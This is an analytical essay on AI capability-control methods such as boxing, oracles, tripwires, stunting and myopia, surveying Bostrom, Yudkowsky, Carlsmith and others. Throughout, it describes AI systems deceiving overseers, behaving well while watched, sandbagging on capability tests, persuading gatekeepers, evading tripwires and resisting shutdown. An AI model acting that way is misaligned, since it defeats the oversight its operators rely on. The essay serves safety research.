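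Bostrom did not keep detection as a separate class. He treated honeypots as a kind of tripwire and discussed random checks and comparisons between oracles in the tenth chapter of his book. Armstrong had also expected checks to work as a deterrent, because an oracle that might get caught would have a reason to behave. Bostrom put deterrence under incentive methods, which include watching the AI and rewarding it for good evaluations. He distinguished these from tripwires, which he said work even if the system does not know what will happen when it breaks a rule.

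Bostrom, who grouped tripwires with boxes, judged detection no more harshly than Armstrong, who treated it as a separate class. Armstrong thought detection was probably too uncertain to rely on, while Bostrom called tripwires important during development.

The book has no separate entry for virtual worlds. The closest thing is an incentive Bostrom calls anthropic capture, which depends on the AI suspecting that it lives in a simulation. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may mostly ignore this suspicion, because it could make far more if its world were real. But an AI that wants only forty-five virtual paperclips could get them in either kind of world, so it might cooperate in case it is in a simulation whose makers reward cooperation. The 2012 scheme requires the operators to build the fake world, whereas anthropic capture only requires the AI to think that someone might have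 built one.

### Discounting and the reward tokens

The high discount rate is the only method in the table that moves from motives to capabilities. It reappears in Bostrom's scheme of reward tokens, where each token is worth 99% of the utility the AI has yet to gain. The tokens are so worth 0.99, 0.0099, 0.000099 and so on, each a hundredth of the one before. In the standard reinforcement learning formula, this corresponds to equal rewards with a discount factor γ of 0.01.

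On Bostrom's figures, the first token alone gives a cooperating AI an expected utility of more than

0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

An AI that defects can expect at most 0.98, provided that losing one token ends the stream.

These bounds make the decision look closer than it is, because the figure for cooperation leaves out every token after the first. Suppose each later token also arrives with a probability of 99%, provided that the AI has received all the earlier ones. The value V of cooperating then satisfies

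V = 0.99 × (0.99 + 0.01V)

which gives about 0.9899, almost a full percentage point more than defection can offer. The same comparison holds at each later step, because the next token is always worth 99% of whatever remains.

The deterrent depends on the loss of a token ending the stream. The AI values tokens by how many it has received, regardless of when they arrive. If the operators withheld one token after a failed rebellion but later resumed the stream, the AI could still collect almost all of its utility, and the 2% risk would hardly deter it. The operators therefore need to be able to destroy the tokens permanently, and the AI has to believe that they would.

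The AI also has to believe that the operators will reward it. Bostrom points out that they might change their minds, raise their standards, fail to recognize that the AI has done its part, or become unable to deliver the reward. If these risks added up to a 10% chance of losing each token despite cooperating, cooperation would be worth at most 0.90. Defection with only a 5% risk would be worth at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, so the AI would rebel. The operators must also be able to tell whether the AI's work is in their interest, since otherwise they may reward it for doing harm.

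Bostrom describes the token scheme as combining an incentive method with motivation selection. John Danaher, who summarized the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found the incentive category slightly confusing because it seemed to overlap with motivation selection. Steep discounting appears in the book as one feature of the token scheme. Bostrom does not list short planning horizons as a method, so his verdicts on the other capability controls don't apply to myopia.

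### Oracles under both headings

Bostrom first discusses oracles as an example of domesticity. An AI whose only goal was to give the most accurate answers possible might turn the whole solar system into computers to check its work. He suggests adding a second goal, to have as little effect on the world as possible beyond the effects of giving accurate and honest answers. He thinks such a goal would work well with a physical box, since the AI could not easily escape and would not want to.

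In the tenth chapter, Bostrom compares oracles with two other types of system. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues broad, long-term goals without waiting for instructions. He argues that the types differ less in what they could achieve than in which precautions work on them. An oracle could give step-by-step instructions for anything a genie could do, or write the code for a genie. But an oracle's makers can use both standard boxing methods and domesticity. A genie is harder to box, and neither method works on a sovereign.

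He also expects an oracle to need a simpler goal than the others. Armstrong had made the related argument that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to hold different values, but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This is plausible for factual questions, such as whether a catalyst will work at a lower temperature, but less plausible for questions on which those groups disagree about what an accurate answer would be.

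Even a simple goal could go wrong if the oracle's understanding of the world changed. Bostrom uses the analogy of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning objects released. An oracle told to minimize its release of phlogiston would have had to decide what to do after learning that phlogiston didn't exist. An oracle might likewise discover that "impact" or "designated resources" rests on a misconception about physics, and its makers would want it to preserve the intention behind the original goal.

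People could also benefit from an oracle they did not trust by asking it for answers they could check. For example, finding a mathematical proof can require more insight than any person has, but checking one is mechanical. Bostrom repeats the proposal for random checks, but adds that it cannot justify trust in answers people are unable to verify, because a deceptive oracle might answer truthfully only when it thought someone could catch it lying. Even useful answers carry some risk, because each one is another opportunity to influence its reader.

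Despite these qualifications, Bostrom doesn't reject oracles. He counts the relative ease of giving an oracle a safe goal and its susceptibility to boxing as reasons to prefer that the first superintelligence be one. His main reservation is that a perfectly obedient oracle could give its operator enormous power, whereas designers might be able to build a sovereign that favored nobody. A stronger box would not remove this risk, which exists even if the oracle never escapes.

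He is more skeptical of a superintelligence that works as a tool. Like Yudkowsky, he worries that it could find a disastrous plan that meets its designers' standard, which would do as much harm if a person carried it out as if an AI did. The software might also plan its own search, and a good plan could begin with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt. It would then be acting much like an agent, even if nobody had designed it as one.

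Other writers continued to treat the oracle as a form of confinement. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a risk model, classes an AI that can only answer questions as one type of confinement and complete disconnection from the world as another. This leaves out the modest goal that makes an oracle partly a case of motivation selection. The paper's list of possible interventions draws heavily on Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (*Physica Scripta*, 2015).

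The survey covered more than the design of a single system. The 2016 model cites it on boards that would review risky AI research, and on two weaknesses of such boards, which might misjudge how dangerous a project was or never hear of a secret one. The two taxonomies leave out such boards because they classify only what a project can do to its own AI.

### The book's verdict on each method

Bostrom rates physical boxes fairly highly. They are easy to build, they work with many kinds of AI and alongside most other precautions, and they are unlikely to cause a disaster that would not have happened anyway. Their main drawback is making the system less useful. They could also make people overconfident, but he thinks people can avoid this by treating the box as "icing on the cake". He has less faith in information controls that depend on a human gatekeeper, because a superintelligence may be able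 to persuade or trick that person. Even so, he thinks a gatekeeper with a narrow text channel could serve as an extra precaution.

Incentives from society, such as laws and trade, restrain a system only while other people or systems are strong enough to impose penalties. A charitable foundation obeys the law partly because a court could fine it or close it, but no court could do that to an AI with overwhelming power. Bostrom therefore thinks such incentives would fail if one AI became far more powerful than everyone else.

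He argues that stunting faces a dilemma. An AI stunted too little may be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent and outgrow its original limits, while one stunted too much is just another piece of dumb software. He grants that a radically stunted AI would be safe, but says it would not solve the larger problem, because some other system could still set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI ability driven by AI systems improving themselves.

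The dilemma depends on there being no useful level of stunting between the two extremes. If an AI became useful at one level of ability and could improve itself only at a much higher one, its makers could aim for the range between them. They might have more room if they could limit each ability separately, a possibility that Katja Grace raises in *Superintelligence 13*. A system could then be excellent at chemistry and poor at programming. Bostrom does not rule out such a range. He is most persuasive about a general superintelligence, because its makers could not count on it lacking the skills to improve itself.

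Bostrom also judges the forms of stunting separately. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on withholding information as the main check on a superintelligence. Such a system might infer more than its data stated, study its own source code and circuitry for clues about its makers, and even work out what kinds of planets, life and societies different laws of physics would produce. This objection does not apply to slow hardware, which does not depend on keeping the AI ignorant. He thinks limits on hardware, or on particular mental faculties, could help during development by slowing the AI's progress and letting its makers test it at several levels of ability.

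Bostrom reaches a similar verdict on tripwires. He doubts that they could restrain a full superintelligence, because people could not be confident that it would fail to find a way around them. The objection to boxes also rests on a clever system finding a flaw that its designers missed. During development, however, he recommends that designers write down how they expect the system to work and install tripwires that go off when it does anything else. Even a harmless violation would show them that they had misunderstood their own system.

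The most ambitious tripwires would scan the AI's thoughts for the moment it first decides to conceal its intentions. Bostrom notes that this may be impossible with some neural networks, because they do not store information in a form that matches human concepts, and that this may be a reason to avoid building such networks. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

Near the end of the ninth chapter, Bostrom warns against ranking the methods to pick the best one. A fairly insecure method may be worth using if it is easy to add to others, and a strong method may be a poor choice if it rules out other safeguards. If a box and a modest goal each had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail only 1% of the time. The failures would not be independent if, for example, an AI that had lost its modest goal worked harder to get out of the box. But the second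 precaution would still be worth having unless it failed every time the first did.

Chapter 12, on how to give a system values, treats capability control as a temporary measure. This fits Bostrom's objection to stunting, since even a box that never leaked would control only the system inside it.

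## Which objections to the box apply to the other methods

The objection that a box leaves other machines unrestricted applies to any method used on a single machine. Other objections to boxing depend on more specific assumptions. The table shows how far the assumptions behind six recurring objections hold for oracles, tripwires, stunting and myopia. Its verdicts are for an unboxed oracle, since a boxed one has every weakness of its box, and for a system that training has successfully made myopic.

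| Objection | What it assumes | Oracle | Tripwire | Stunting | Myopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system persuades people | People read its output, can fall for it and can do what it wants | Yes | Only when people decide how to respond to an alarm | Only if the system keeps the skill | Only for quick gains |
| The barrier has an unforeseen leak | Safety depends on closing every route | Only for signals outside its answers | Yes, for dangers nobody listed | Yes for withheld knowledge, hardly for slow hardware | No |
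| The system behaves well while people watch | People trust a clean record, and the system gains by waiting | Yes, for answers people check | Yes, most directly | Only when people test how weak it is | No |
| Safety costs usefulness | The restriction removes something users want | Partly | Mainly through false alarms | Yes | Yes, for long tasks |
| Someone else builds an unrestricted system | A rival gains by skipping the method | Yes | Weakly | Strongly | Yes, for long tasks |
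| The method works only for a time | Protection shrinks as systems improve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as systems can do more in a short time |

### Persuasion and missing skills

The persuasion objection usually concerns a boxed AI's gatekeeper, as it does in LessWrong's *AI Boxing*. An oracle's users are in a worse position, because a gatekeeper who doubts his own judgment can refuse everything, while people ask an oracle questions in order to act on the answers. The chemical company would be safe if it rejected every material the oracle proposed, but then it would have no reason to keep the oracle.

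An oracle's users do have one advantage over a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper who gives in once may lose control of the system for good, while a chemist who believes one bad answer suffers only the harm that answer can do. But an answer could be an argument for giving the oracle more access. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise this worry about Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. They think that even a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it more tools.

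Stunting could remove the danger by leaving a system without the skill of persuasion. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) imagines a system that is skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, social persuasion, investing or military strategy. He thinks it would be much less dangerous than a general system and about as useful for curing cancer. A boxed catalyst system of that kind would lack the skill to persuade its gatekeeper to release it.

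Such a system may be hard to build. Carlsmith points out that developers may train a model to a general level of ability before they specialize it, so it could pick up social skills they didn't intend. Several specialists working together could also act much like one general agent. A system that keeps learning while it works might regain abilities its developers removed, though they can prevent this more easily if they fix its internal settings beforehand. The catalyst system would also need some grasp of what chemists find convincing in order to explain a material to them. Even a system that is very bad at persuasion could do harm through text, because a chemist might follow a dangerous recipe that came with no argument for using it.

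A tripwire that cuts the power automatically gives the system no chance to persuade anyone before the restart, but one that only alerts an engineer and waits for her decision lets the system try to persuade her while it is still running. A myopic system would use persuasion only for quick gains. It might flatter the chemist who is rating its current answer, but it would not spend months winning her trust so that she would eventually connect it to the network.

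### Leaks without a box

In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky contrasts ordinary engineering with computer security. An engineer needs to find only one bridge design that stays up, while a security designer needs a system that withstands every attack its opponents can mount. A long record of failed attacks is evidence that a system is secure, but not proof. Boxing is a security problem in this sense, so a single overlooked channel can defeat it.

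A tripwire has the same weakness when its designers list forbidden actions, because the system needs only one harmful action that they left out. They can instead list the actions they expect and have the tripwire go off at anything else, as Bostrom recommended for systems under development. The system then has to find a harmful action among the permitted ones, which is harder. This causes more false alarms, though. If the tripwire fired wrongly once in every 1,000 actions, and the catalyst system took 5,000 actions a day, work would stop about five times a day, and the staff would soon want to loosen the rules.

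Whether the objections to the box apply to stunting depends on what the makers withhold. If they withhold knowledge, the system can infer it, and nobody can list every way it might do so. Slow hardware can fail in far fewer ways. The system could find a more efficient method of calculation or gain the use of other computers. Using other computers requires a connection to the outside, so a box around slow hardware protects the speed limit even if the box would be a poor safeguard by itself.

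Myopia has no leak of this kind. A myopic system ignores next month's opportunities even when it can see them, so it isn't pressing against a barrier. Its training can still go wrong.

### Good behavior under observation

A box can hold a deceptive system as long as it stays shut. The system's good behavior becomes dangerous only when people take it as a reason to open the box. A tripwire works only by observing something, so the treacherous turn threatens it more directly. Carlsmith notes that engineers rarely face this problem, because planes, rockets and nuclear plants may be dangerous but never try to look safer than they are.

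How much this matters depends on whether people want the tripwire to restrain the system or to test its goals. Suppose the catalyst system leaves the instrument settings alone because it suspects that touching them would cut its power. The tripwire has then worked as a safeguard, and will keep working while the system remains suspicious and sees no way around it, but the company has learned nothing about the system's goals. The company makes its mistake when it treats this as a passed test and removes the tripwire because it has never gone off.

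A related problem arises if the makers of a stunted system use tests to learn how weak it is, since the system might fail the tests on purpose. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith suggests also predicting a system's abilities from its training data. This would make the makers harder to fool, because the system can't change its training data by failing tests.

Waiting is an investment, and a sufficiently myopic system doesn't invest. Suppose that tampering with the instruments would earn the catalyst system 10 points now but get it shut down, while ten steps of good behavior would get it released, which is worth 1,000 points to it. From where it stands now, the release is worth

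1,000 × γ¹⁰

points, where γ is again the weight it gives to each further step. With γ at 0.99, that comes to about 904 points, so the system waits. With γ at 0.5, it comes to just under 1 point, so the system tampers at once and sets off the tripwire. Myopia would therefore make tripwires and honeypots more informative, because a system with bad goals would gain little by hiding them.

All of this is lost if the training produces a system that cares about the distant future, which Carlsmith thinks is the likely default result of reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. If such a system understood what its trainers wanted, it would also have a reason to pass for a myopic one, so the objection about good behavior applies again when people check whether the training worked. Carlsmith sees some hope because myopia is a fairly coarse property, and so may be easier to produce and check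 for than finer details of a system's goals.

Real myopia also wouldn't prevent harm that takes little time. A very capable system could do a lot of damage in an hour, and Carlsmith observes that how long a horizon is safe can change with what a system can do in that time. A one-day horizon might be safe if a system needs a week to break into a computer, but not if it needs only an afternoon.

### Usefulness, rivals and time

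The objection that safety measures make a system less useful means little unless we specify what the system is for. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry on a website for which Yudkowsky wrote extensively about AI safety, sets a very high standard, requiring information important enough to change the course of larger events. According to the entry, the central difficulty is finding a channel through which the system can convey such information but cannot manipulate the operators. A boxed system might safely report that a theorem stated in advance has a proof in set theory, but nobody knows how to save the world with such reports.

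A chemical company needs less from an oracle. One that only named promising materials could pay for itself many times over, even if it were useless for preventing a catastrophe. The objection to narrow channels is convincing if the limited system is supposed to protect everyone from later, unrestricted ones, but much weaker if people only want to use the system without being harmed by it.

Myopia makes systems less useful for long-term tasks. People have long-term aims, and Carlsmith expects demand for systems that can run a factory or manage a series of experiments without supervision. Myopic systems could still do parts of that work, and could draw up long-term plans for people to carry out, but each handover takes time, and competitors would feel pressure to eliminate them.

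Dung and Mai call such losses a safety tax, meaning whatever people give up to make a system safe. Their example is a proposal to build only systems at the level of 2010, which could not cause a catastrophe. This is the most extreme form of stunting, and it would fail even without a technical flaw, because the benefits of more capable systems are large enough that many developers would keep building them.

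The objection about rivals follows from the size of this tax, so it also applies outside capability control. Dung and Mai apply it to Scientist AI, whose safety is supposed to come from having no goals, because they expect such a system to be substantially less capable than conventional ones for the foreseeable future. A system with perfect values would face the same objection if it cost ten times as much. A tripwire that hardly ever fired by mistake, however, would give a rival little reason to do without it. Critics who raised this objection against boxes, stunting and tripwires together had found a real problem, but how much it affects a method depends on the size of the tax, not the class of method.

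Katja Grace raised this objection in *Superintelligence 13* but doubted it in the next paragraph. She thought a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its users' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. The fact that control works only for a time would matter less if people used that time to reach such a situation.

### The case against relying on any of them

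Yudkowsky offers an argument that would count against all these methods, at least as a main line of defense. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes that the operators and an advanced AI should, by design, never come into conflict. The argument assumes that an AI works by searching for strategies. If its makers cut its internet connection because they expect it to look for a way online, they are relying on that search to fail, even though it may consider types of strategies they have never thought of. And if the search does fail, they have still built a machine that looks for ways to defeat them.

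Proof that there were no leaks would satisfy someone who worries about them, but Yudkowsky would still ask why anyone was running the search. He compares running it to building a toaster with a tiny refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* turns the idea into a thought experiment in which the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do something terrible, only ignorance or weakness had been stopping it, and its designers should treat that as a bug even if they think the scenario is unlikely. Similarly, if NASA learned that an alignment of four planets would make a rocket explode, its engineers would fix the program even if no such alignment was due for a century.

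Boxing the catalyst system fails this test, because a box could not hold an omnipotent system. Slow hardware and a censored library also fail if the system would do harm with more speed or knowledge. Myopia alone fails too, because a system that can bring about any outcome at once does not need to plan ahead, so only its immediate goal would matter. An oracle passes only if its goal is modest enough that, even with unlimited power, it would still just answer the question.

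But Yudkowsky distinguishes between kinds of restriction. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes three ways to handle, for example, an AI suddenly gaining an internet connection. A directed AI uses the connection well, because it has good goals and understands how to achieve them. A limited AI does nothing with it, because its programmers have not yet approved thinking about the internet. An opposed AI would misuse it if it could, so its programmers try to prevent that. Yudkowsky accepts direction and limitation as primary defenses and keeps opposition as a fallback.

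That division groups the methods differently from Bostrom's. Boxing a system that wants to get out is opposition, and so is a power cut that the system would prevent if it could. A system that makes no plans outside chemistry is limited rather than opposed, even though its makers have restricted what it can do, which is close to stunting. Myopia also counts as a limit when it works, because the system never starts searching for long-range schemes. A tripwire can count too, if the system doesn't oppose it. The entry on omnipotence objects to a plan in which programmers watch for sudden gains in power and press a pause button, since the gains might come faster than they can react. It recommends an AI that detects its own unapproved gains and pauses itself.

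In *Niceness is the first line of defense*, Yudkowsky describes boxing as a backstop in case the AI turns out to want to do harm, and he doesn't advise leaving it out. He compares it to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they don't intend the reactor to melt down. If an AI that was supposed to be content tried to escape, its makers should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed. Bostrom would use tripwires in nearly the same way during development.

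Nobody knows how to follow the principle in full, and Arbital calls implementing it a major open problem. Yudkowsky writes in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* that for every proposed safeguard, designers should immediately ask how to avoid giving the AI a reason to oppose it. An off switch shows how hard this is. If designers make the AI want the switch to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they also make it want people to be able to press the switch when they choose, it has a reason to influence their choice. If they make it want to shut down when someone presses the switch, it may build another agent to finish its task.

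The argument also assumes that developers can tell which searches their system is running. According to Arbital, everything inside an AI is ultimately the result of its designers' choices. This is true, but designers have less control than it suggests. As Carlsmith explains, much of machine learning selects systems that perform well without directly setting their goals. Developers who train a system this way may not know whether it would search for a way out. The advice not to build a system that would do so is sound, but developers may be unable to confirm that they have followed it. Until they can, they will depend on the fallback measures more than Yudkowsky would like.

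### Imperfect layers

Defenders of the limited methods can reply that no single method has to be good enough on its own. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that one brilliant idea will not solve the problem, and that safety will require defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. Using more safeguards than just a box and a modest goal could reduce the risk much further. In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if the ten always fail in the same circumstances, the risk is still 10%, the same as with one technique.

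Real safeguards probably lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a probability c that something defeats every layer at once, and that otherwise each layer fails independently with probability q. With n layers, the chance that all of them fail is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

Let c be 1% and q about 9.1%, so that each layer alone still fails 10% of the time. Two layers reduce the risk to about 1.8%, and three to about 1.1%. Ten layers reduce it to 1.0%, which is a hundred million times the risk with ten independent layers. After the third layer, almost the only way to make the system safer is to address the common cause.

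So it matters a good deal which methods people combine. A box with a text channel and an oracle can both fail because someone believes what the system writes, so putting an oracle in a box adds less protection against persuasion than two safeguards might suggest. An automatic power cut fails for different reasons, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment until after it has fired. Myopia and tripwires help each other when the system really is myopic. But if the system secretly plans ahead, myopia has already failed and the system has a motive to evade the tripwires, so the two may well fail together, though slow hardware would still slow the system down.

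Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for training or designing safer AI against seven conditions under which they might fail. They concluded that several inexpensive methods that rely on feedback to the system share almost all their weaknesses. Their analysis, which they call exploratory, does not cover monitoring or tests of dangerous abilities, but they expect these to be promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques studied. By that reasoning, a safeguard's value depends partly on how much it differs from the others, so a fairly weak tripwire could be worth more than another strong training method.

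Extra layers can also make things worse. Yudkowsky's example is the German Enigma machine, which encrypted each letter by passing it through a series of wheels. Its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers. A safeguard for AI could go wrong in a similar way. If engineers read a system's logs to catch it misbehaving, the logs give it another way to influence them.

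The example is stronger evidence against adding parts that interact than against safeguards in general. The reflector made the code easier to read because it changed how the rest of the cipher worked. A guard at the door of the cipher room would not have had that effect, and a switch that cuts power from outside the computer is more like the guard. Someone proposing a new layer should therefore be able to say how it changes the existing layers, which is easier if the new layer is simple.

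### Superintelligent and weaker targets

For a superintelligence, the common cause in that calculation is the system's own ability, which could defeat the gatekeeper, find the leak and recognize the test. Layers that would fail separately against a weaker system might all fail against this one. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's warning about a superintelligence, "sooner or later, it will out," and attributes the field's traditional skepticism about boxing mainly to a fear of superhuman strategies, which people could not have devised themselves or cannot recognize as dangerous while they are under way.

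If people can recognize every harmful strategy available to a system, they need not fear that it will find one they can't recognize. They still have to look at the right moment and respond in time, and they may not understand what is going on inside the system, but more staff or faster checks could reduce those problems. The original argument against boxes does not establish how hard these problems are.

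The distinction matters most for stunting. By Carlsmith's definition, a full superintelligence is vastly better than people at every cognitive task, so it cannot be a poor persuader. Its makers could at most keep it from being even better, which he thinks might still matter if weaker AI systems were helping to defend against it. Boxes and monitors don't make an AI less intelligent, so they could in principle contain a superintelligence. But Carlsmith expects that people would need superhuman help to find and block all its options, and some reason to trust that help. Myopia is also compatible with any level of intelligence, though a time horizon short enough to make a superintelligence safe might be too short for most purposes.

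Carlsmith sees more promise in systems that are too weak to overpower humanity, given the precautions around them, but strong enough to make people much more competent at dealing with AI. These systems would fall in the middle range that the stunting dilemma leaves out. That range may be hard to aim for, because an AI's abilities are likely to be uneven. A system that is roughly human in most respects could be far better than any person at breaking into computers, so its operators would have to assess each skill separately before calling it weak.

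They would also need to use the time well. According to the IEET summary of his chapter, Bostrom thought that control methods had to be in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over everyone. Before then, boxes, tripwires and stunting might still control it. But Carlsmith warned in 2022 against assuming that people could ask a moderately capable system how to make the next one safe. It might have no adequate plan, and the more capable system they built to replace it might not have one either. They could keep building more capable systems until they had one that they could no longer control.

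### Questions for experiment

Several verdicts in the table depend on empirical questions. Myopia answers the objection about good behavior only if short-horizon training produces systems that ignore later gains, even in situations unlike their training. It would also help to know how well such systems perform when an overseer has to judge the value of each step for them.

Stunting depends mainly on whether developers can remove one skill or body of knowledge without damaging the rest. If a system can't explain things clearly without also being able to persuade, stunting offers little protection to anyone who wants explanations. It also matters whether the system can recover what it lost through a little more training or an internet search.

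A tripwire's value depends on how often systems recognize a test and whether they behave differently when they do. If a system recognized every honeypot but still misbehaved, its awareness would do little to weaken the tripwire. Researchers would need to measure recognition and behavior separately, and repeat the measurements as systems improved.

The safety of an oracle may depend partly on how people respond to its answers. Experiments could measure how often an answer changes the mind of someone with good reasons to doubt it, and whether restricting the form of the answer makes much difference. Oracles may also disappear for commercial reasons, without anyone having shown that they were unsafe, if customers won't accept a system that only answers questions and developers keep adding the ability to act.

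## 2014–2023: how the grouping was repeated and contested

Bostrom reached separate conclusions about boxing, stunting and tripwires, but people who knew his book only through summaries could have missed them. If people came to apply the objections against boxing to the other methods, their reliance on summaries may well be the reason.

Katja Grace's reading guide, *Superintelligence 13*, and John Danaher's account for the IEET both summarized the same chapter of Bostrom's book in 2014, the year it was published. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) reprinted Bostrom's classification before proving a theorem about computers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of tasks. The computer scientist Stuart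 Russell discussed oracles in *Human Compatible* (2019). The EA Forum and an online encyclopedia also have entries on capability control, and editors were still revising the encyclopedia's entry in September 2026.

| Summary | Methods | Objections | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence 13* | Boxing, incentives, stunting, tripwires | Boxing: small interactions are hard to eliminate. Stunting: hard to get right, and a strong AI infers much from little. Tripwires: none of their own | Helpful in the short term, while people find better solutions |
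| IEET | The same four | Boxing: hidden leaks, gullible gatekeepers, lost functions. Incentives: the AI may not trust people to pay. Stunting: too much or too little. Tripwires: the AI may evade them, and developers may lose patience | Control of either class must be in place before superintelligence |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | The same four | Boxing: isolation forfeits the benefits, and any channel is risky. Incentives: the AI may not trust people to pay. Stunting and tripwires: none | Containment is impossible in principle |
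| Everitt and colleagues | Boxing, oracles, tripwires | Boxing: may not hold a highly intelligent AGI. Oracles and tripwires: none | Boxing may still be useful for more limited AGIs |
| Russell | A boxed oracle | It would have reasons to escape, such as gaining computing power or choosing its own questions | Build one if superintelligence is known to be a decade away |
| EA Forum | Boxing, incentives, stunting, tripwires | None | None |
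| Online encyclopedia | Off switches, oracles, hiding information, boxing | Off switches: the AI may disable them. Oracles: they may lie. Boxing: hacking, persuasion, lost usefulness | Works less well as AI becomes more intelligent, so only a supplement |

None of the seven lists myopia as a method. Grace and Danaher come closest, because both describe Bostrom's heavily discounted reward tokens. Neither objects to short horizons as such. Grace suggests steep discounting as a research project for readers who want to control an AI they do not trust, along with working out a cryptographic box and finding uses for an AI that is malicious but constrained. She compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for something better.

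Her guide also quotes people who thought Bostrom had made control look too hard. The reviewer Brian Clegg wanted more thought about ways to cut the power manually, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The writer Kevin Kelly expected people to keep reprogramming AI systems whenever they disliked the results.

Danaher raises separate objections to boxing, stunting and tripwires. He discusses a manipulated gatekeeper only in connection with boxes that restrict information, and he grants that manipulation might be difficult if the AI could answer only "yes" or "no". His objections to stunting and tripwires don't depend on the AI persuading anyone. His example of stunting is an AI that can process only facts about peptide chemistry, but those facts might still contain clues about other subjects. For tripwires, he mentions developers who grow impatient with repeated interruptions.

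Everitt and colleagues treat boxing and oracles together, partly because restricting the channels of almost any AGI can turn it into an oracle. They discuss tripwires separately, with an example based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that maximizes reward. Suppose that every reward lies between −1 and 0, and that the model counts everything after the agent's death as 0. An agent that expects an average of −0.5 per step for another hundred steps expects a total of −50, so it would do better to end its existence. Such a system might destroy itself once it was intelligent enough to work out how. Unlike boxing, this scheme doesn't require anyone to watch the system or resist its arguments, but it relies on the system's goals, so Bostrom would normally count it as motivation selection.

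Two of the texts do apply objections to boxing to other control methods. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in the journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, cite Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment as showing that an AI that only answers open-ended questions is vulnerable to social engineering. The experiment is only indirect evidence about an oracle outside a box. The encyclopedia goes further, giving "AI confinement" as another name for all capability control. It also credits Vinge and Yampolskiy with the view that a more intelligent system is more likely to escape "capability control methods", although Vinge's argument was about confinement. A reader could easily conclude that the arguments against boxing also rule out limiting an AI to slow hardware.

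The EA Forum entry groups the methods without rejecting any of them. An early version contained only a definition, and an editor later added the list. Boxing is the only one of the four methods with its own entry among the related links, though one kind of incentive also has an entry there. Readers who wanted to learn more about capability control would therefore have found boxing the easiest method to read about.

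### A theorem about every program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether one procedure could examine any program and decide whether running it would harm people. Their theorem is about prediction, although the title suggests a proof that every form of boxing fails.

They start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can always tell whether a program will finish or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that uses it to forecast its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the forecast is that it will stop and stopping if the forecast is that it will run forever. The forecast would be wrong in both cases.

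The argument about harm then takes five steps:

1. Assume there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R, run on data D, will harm humans. A guard could use it to block harmful programs and allow all the others.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and, if T ever finishes, does something that is known to harm people.
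3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its harmful instruction.
4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T finishes on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, they also assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, can include any data such a program might use. Deciding whether the machine is harmful would then require judging arbitrary programs.

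Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that nobody can currently certify as safe. It checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. Pérez-Acle tested the program for up to a million steps and found nothing wrong. A program based on the false claim that every square is below one million failed the same kind of test at step 1,001.

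The journal version makes a more careful claim than the 2016 paper. Its abstract says that "total containment" is impossible but that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. Even a method that was wrong once in a trillion cases would not meet the theorem's standard, which is zero errors.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct verdict on every program, but it does not imply that there is a particular program whose safety no one can establish. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no general method can settle every mathematical statement.

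The response was partly aimed at press reports claiming the paper showed that nobody could design a complex AI without unintended consequences. It also questions the added assumption. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they choose to calculate, and engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. CSER concedes that such an AI might still be too complicated to predict in practice.

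Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricting the programs and inputs, as engineers do when they verify the software for train scheduling. They rejected this for superintelligence because they thought the restrictions would prevent it from helping with epidemics, poverty and climate change, as people would want it to. This argument about usefulness is much weaker for a system that only has to find a catalyst.

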